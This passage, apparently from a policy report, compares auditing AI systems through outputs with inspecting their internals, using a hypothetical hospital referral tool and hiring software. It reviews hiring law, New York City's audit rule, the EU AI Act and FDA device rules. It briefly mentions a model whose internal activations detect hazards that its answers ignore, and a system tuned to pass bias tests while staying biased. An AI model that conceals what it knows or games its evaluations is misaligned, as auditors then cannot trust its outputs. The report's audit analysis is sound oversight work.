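A model's activations may also contain information that its answers don't use. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study by Basu and colleagues in which hazard detection was 53 percentage points higher from a model's activations than in its output. An auditor who looked only at the activations might have concluded that the model dealt with these hazards well.

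### Is openness the right test?

Casper and colleagues give several reasons for wanting more than black-box access. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss unusual failures. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the tests can improve the results without fixing the fault. With access to the weights, auditors can search for failures more efficiently and retrain the model to reveal abilities it doesn't normally show. They can also test a safety filter separately from the model behind it, and trace a fault to its cause.

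Companies have argued the opposite. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. To protect trade secrets, they suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights, or having them work in a secure room.

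Konrad and colleagues accept that internal evidence is useful but deny that it should decide whether an organisation may use a system. They compare AI with surgery. Nobody requires a theory of how a surgeon thinks before allowing her to operate. Hospitals rely on her training and exams, the monitoring of her results, her liability for mistakes and the possibility of withdrawing her licence. In the same way, they would approve an AI system for one specific use, and only if it meets six conditions:

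- most real use falls within the approved purpose
- someone independent can check the outputs
- the deployer monitors results after release
- a named organisation is responsible
- the people affected can appeal
- there are rules fixed in advance for withdrawing approval

A system that lacks any one of these would not get approval, however well its makers understood it.

The two positions are less opposed than they look, because Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with finding faults, while Konrad and colleagues are mainly concerned with who may use a system and under what conditions. Even a fully transparent tool would be a bad choice for a hospital if nobody were responsible for its mistakes.

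They do conflict when a deployment is small. Konrad and colleagues say that understanding a model's internals is unnecessary where someone can check its outputs independently. But a fault that affects one decision in 1,000 would probably not appear in a year at the invented hospital, so checking every output and monitoring every result would not reveal it. The comparison with surgeons is also weaker here. A new surgeon has already operated under supervision, and her examiners have long experience of the mistakes surgeons make, but nobody has comparable experience of how a new model fails.

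Whether auditors must look inside the referral tool, and where they should start, therefore depends on what they are worried about:

| Situation | What to inspect first |
|---|---|
| The tool applies a formula or a short list of rules | The rules, because reading them may settle the question |
| The hospital is about to buy a new scanner or treat a new group of patients | The training data, to find gaps that test cases should cover |
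| The hospital doubts that auditors get the same answers as patients do | The code and settings of the installed version, then the scores or activations behind its answers |
| A long enough clean record would take longer to collect than the provider will keep the model | The weights and activations, using a method whose sensitivity someone has measured on similar planted faults |

If none of these applies, specialists' time is probably better spent reviewing cases and building test files. Inspecting the weights can also wait if nobody has measured how often the method finds faults, because a pass would then be worth as much evidence as an unknown number of clean decisions, possibly none.

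## What do laws and regulators accept when the numbers are small?

A deployer that makes 200 decisions a year can rarely tell from its own record whether its tool is safe or fair. A law can postpone judgment until there are more cases, accept evidence from other users or from tests, or excuse the deployer. American hiring law, New York City's hiring rules, the EU's AI Act and American medical device law combine these approaches differently, and none specifies how many cases are enough.

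The two sets of hiring rules would not cover the invented referral tool, so the example for them is a hypothetical employer whose software screens 200 applicants a year for one job, 20 of them from group B.

### Small numbers in American hiring law

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations. When an employer's figures suggest adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines also allow evidence of the selection procedure's impact over a longer period and of its impact where others used it in the same manner and in similar circumstances.

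Suppose the software selects 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B in its first year. The gap isn't statistically significant, as at the hospital with the same rates, so the employer can rely on the exception for small numbers. If the second year has the same rates, chance alone would produce a gap this large over the two years less than 2 percent of the time, so the exception no longer applies.

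Evidence from other employers would be available sooner, but AI makes that evidence easier to dispute. A supplier that trains a separate model for each client, as pymetrics did, could argue that no other employer uses the same procedure.

Both provisions apply only when the small record already looks bad. Under section 15 of the Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), an employer whose record is too small to show anything should keep collecting data on each step of the selection process until there is enough to rule out adverse impact, or until the job changes substantially. The rule dates from 1978 and doesn't mention a change of model, but that would be an equally good reason to restart data collection. If an employer keeps no records, the Code of Federal Regulations allows federal agencies to infer adverse impact from the missing data.

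### What federal policy has changed

The Guidelines rest on disparate impact, which makes an employer liable for a practice that disadvantages a group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. In 2025 President Trump ordered the government to eliminate this kind of liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, then stopped using the theory in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can have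 inherent biases.

In June 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that called the Guidelines' reading of the law unconstitutional. Crowell & Moring points out that the opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still be liable for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has nevertheless removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

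The EEOC also plans to repeal the Guidelines themselves. Its regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In October the proposal was with the White House. But DirectEmployers (2026) reports that in June the White House extended approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements, unchanged, until June 2029. Seyfarth describes two separate EEOC initiatives on the Guidelines, one of which would rescind the interpretive provisions. Employers might therefore have to keep counting applicants by group after the government has withdrawn its rules for interpreting the counts.

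Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if unintended (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires employers to tell applicants about such tools. It doesn't require bias audits, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when judging discrimination claims.

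A rejected applicant or a state agency is now most likely to challenge the employer with 200 applicants. The applicant sees only one decision and so has little reason to suspect a pattern.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year, whether or not anyone has complained. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of these, such as Asian women, then divides it by the rate of the group selected most often. The employer must publish the results, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

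The auditor must normally use data from real use. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) makes exceptions for short records and illustrates them with three cases:

| The user's own record | What the audit may use |
|---|---|
| None, because the tool is new to this employer | Other employers' records, or test data |
| Six months, too little for a "statistically significant" audit | Other employers' records, if the user contributes its own, or test data |
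| Three years, with statistically significant data | Its own record, or a combined one that includes it, but not test data |

An employer that relies on test data must publicly explain why and say where the data came from. This arrangement is sensible because it allows artificial cases only when there are too few real ones, and it requires users who want to benefit from a combined record to contribute to it. But a combined record can hide disparities at individual employers, as the pymetrics data showed.

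The rule doesn't specify how many applicants an audit needs to be statistically significant, and one of its examples suggests a low standard. In it, an employer audits a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", using its own data on 168 applicants. Two of the groups have only four members each. In one of these, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, two scored above the median, giving the group a ratio of 0.67. If a third had, the ratio would have been 1.00. An employer with 200 applicants could reasonably conclude from this example that its own data is enough, and publish ratios that one applicant's score could change this much.

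The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) links this exclusion to the Uniform Guidelines. The summary must still give the group's size, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for excluding it.

A percentage is the wrong measure of whether a group is too small to judge. With 168 applicants, a group of four is 2.4 percent of the data, so the auditor has to calculate its ratio. But the auditor may leave out a group of 119 among 6,000 applicants from 30 employers, even though that group is large enough to reveal a serious disparity. Combining records from more employers doesn't help a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of applicants, because its share stays the same and the auditor never has to calculate its ratio. A minimum number of people, together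 with a confidence interval, would serve these groups better.

Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had received very few complaints and had not looked into why. Cunningham and Witt add that when the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same sample of companies as the city, they found many more possible violations. A regulator that waits for complaints will learn least about small deployments, because hardly anyone involved sees more than one decision.

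### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the main duty to the provider, which is best placed to combine records. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The referral tool would normally be high-risk because EU law treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device, and an outside organisation, called a notified body, must assess most such software before sale.

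The duty doesn't guarantee a complete record. Under Article 72, deployers may supply the data, but the Act doesn't require a hospital to send the provider every decision and its outcome. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, inform the provider where relevant, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. At the invented hospital, six months of logs contain 100 decisions, a third of the number needed to support a failure rate of 1 percent. A hospital that wants to audit the tool should therefore keep its logs much longer.

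Hospitals have stricter duties once they notice a problem. If a hospital has reason to think the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority. It must also report any serious incident it identifies, first to the provider. The provider normally has at most 15 days to tell the authority, or 10 if someone may have died as a result. For medical devices, Article 73 limits the provider's report to breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination, because device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries.

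These duties suit harms that someone can recognise in a single case, but a 10-point gap in referral rates is visible only in a large set of cases. The provider could detect it with data from all 30 hospitals, but only if the hospitals recorded which patients belonged to group B.

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious individually but could together change the balance of benefit and risk. If the referral tool's failure rate doubled from 1 to 2 percent, the expected number of failures across 30 hospitals would rise from 60 to 120 a year, too large an increase to attribute to luck. The rule works only if hospitals recognise the failures and report them to the provider.

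The Act also lets authorities look inside a system, in stages. Under Article 74, they can demand the provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can obtain the source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and if tests and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. Annex VII goes further for medical devices, giving the notified body that assesses them access, on similar conditions, to the trained model, including its parameters.

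This order is reasonable for most systems, since outside tests are often cheaper and sometimes find as much. The condition should be easier to meet for a low-volume deployment, because tests often can't supply enough realistic cases. But a short deployment record isn't a reason for access under the Act, so an authority would still have to show that its other checks had failed.

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*), but the EU has postponed them (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when their date arrives are largely exempt until their design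 changes significantly. A hospital that buys the referral tool in 2027 might therefore use it for years without these protections.

### Medical devices in the United States

Section 520(o) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device, provided that it doesn't analyse medical images and that doctors can review the basis of its advice for themselves. The provider of the referral tool might claim this exclusion because the tool reads written files. The claim would be weak if the tool didn't give reasons that a doctor could check.

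If the tool is a device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will usually examine evidence about it before sale. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers report performance both overall and for relevant subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race or clinical site. Such recommendations are not binding, and the draft sets no minimum number of patients for a subgroup. A manufacturer could report a result for group B from 20 patients, and a reviewer would then have to judge whether the resulting wide confidence interval was acceptable.

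After approving a device, the FDA depends heavily on incident reports. Manufacturers have 30 days to report that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions that injured nobody. A wrongly withheld referral would be reported only if someone connected a patient's later injury with the tool's advice, which is unlikely when the harm is a delay of several years.

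The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study certain devices after they go on sale, including those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. Section 522 of the same Act generally limits such an order to 36 months. In that time, one hospital would make 600 decisions, and if none failed, they would support a failure rate of at most 0.5 percent. All 30 hospitals would make 18,000 decisions, including 1,800 for patients from group B, and if none failed, they would support a rate below 0.02 percent. This is the FDA's most useful power for low-volume tools, but manufacturers don't have to do such a study until the agency orders one.

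The FDA's humanitarian device exemption covers devices for conditions that affect at most 8,000 people a year in the United States, if no comparable device is available. The manufacturer has to show that the device poses no unreasonable risk and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk of harm, but doesn't have to prove that it is effective. For a diagnostic device, the limit applies to the number of people who would be tested with it each year. The referral tool makes 6,000 decisions a year at 30 hospitals, so it might qualify, but it would reach the limit if ten more hospitals of the same size adopted it.

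A trial of normal size may be impossible for a rare condition, and without the exemption patients might get no device at all. But the exemption also means that the devices with the least evidence before sale have the fewest cases to reveal a fault afterwards. A committee at each hospital has to approve the device's use, but it sees only local cases. Most AI devices take a different route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

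### Who could see a problem, and who could look inside?

Under all four regimes, the provider is the organisation most likely to hold enough data to spot a shared fault, such as an inability to read photographed scan reports. But none requires hospitals or employers to send the provider every decision with its outcome. Regulators receive even less. New York City gets published summaries, and the FDA and European authorities mostly get incident reports, without the totals needed to calculate a rate.

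Access to the model is just as uneven. A bias audit under Local Law 144 examines only outputs, and the rule gives the auditor no right to demand code, weights or training data. The FDA can withhold approval until a manufacturer answers its questions about the model, and its inspectors can later examine the company's records. In an American discrimination lawsuit, a court can order an employer or supplier to disclose relevant internal material, but only after someone suspects discrimination and sues. The EU's powers are the clearest, though they don't apply to medical devices until 2028.

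None of these rules gives the deployer itself a right to inspect the model. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to use contracts that require suppliers to support audits and give notice of changes. A hospital would need the same terms and access to the combined record of all the tool's users. It is in the best position to get these before it buys.
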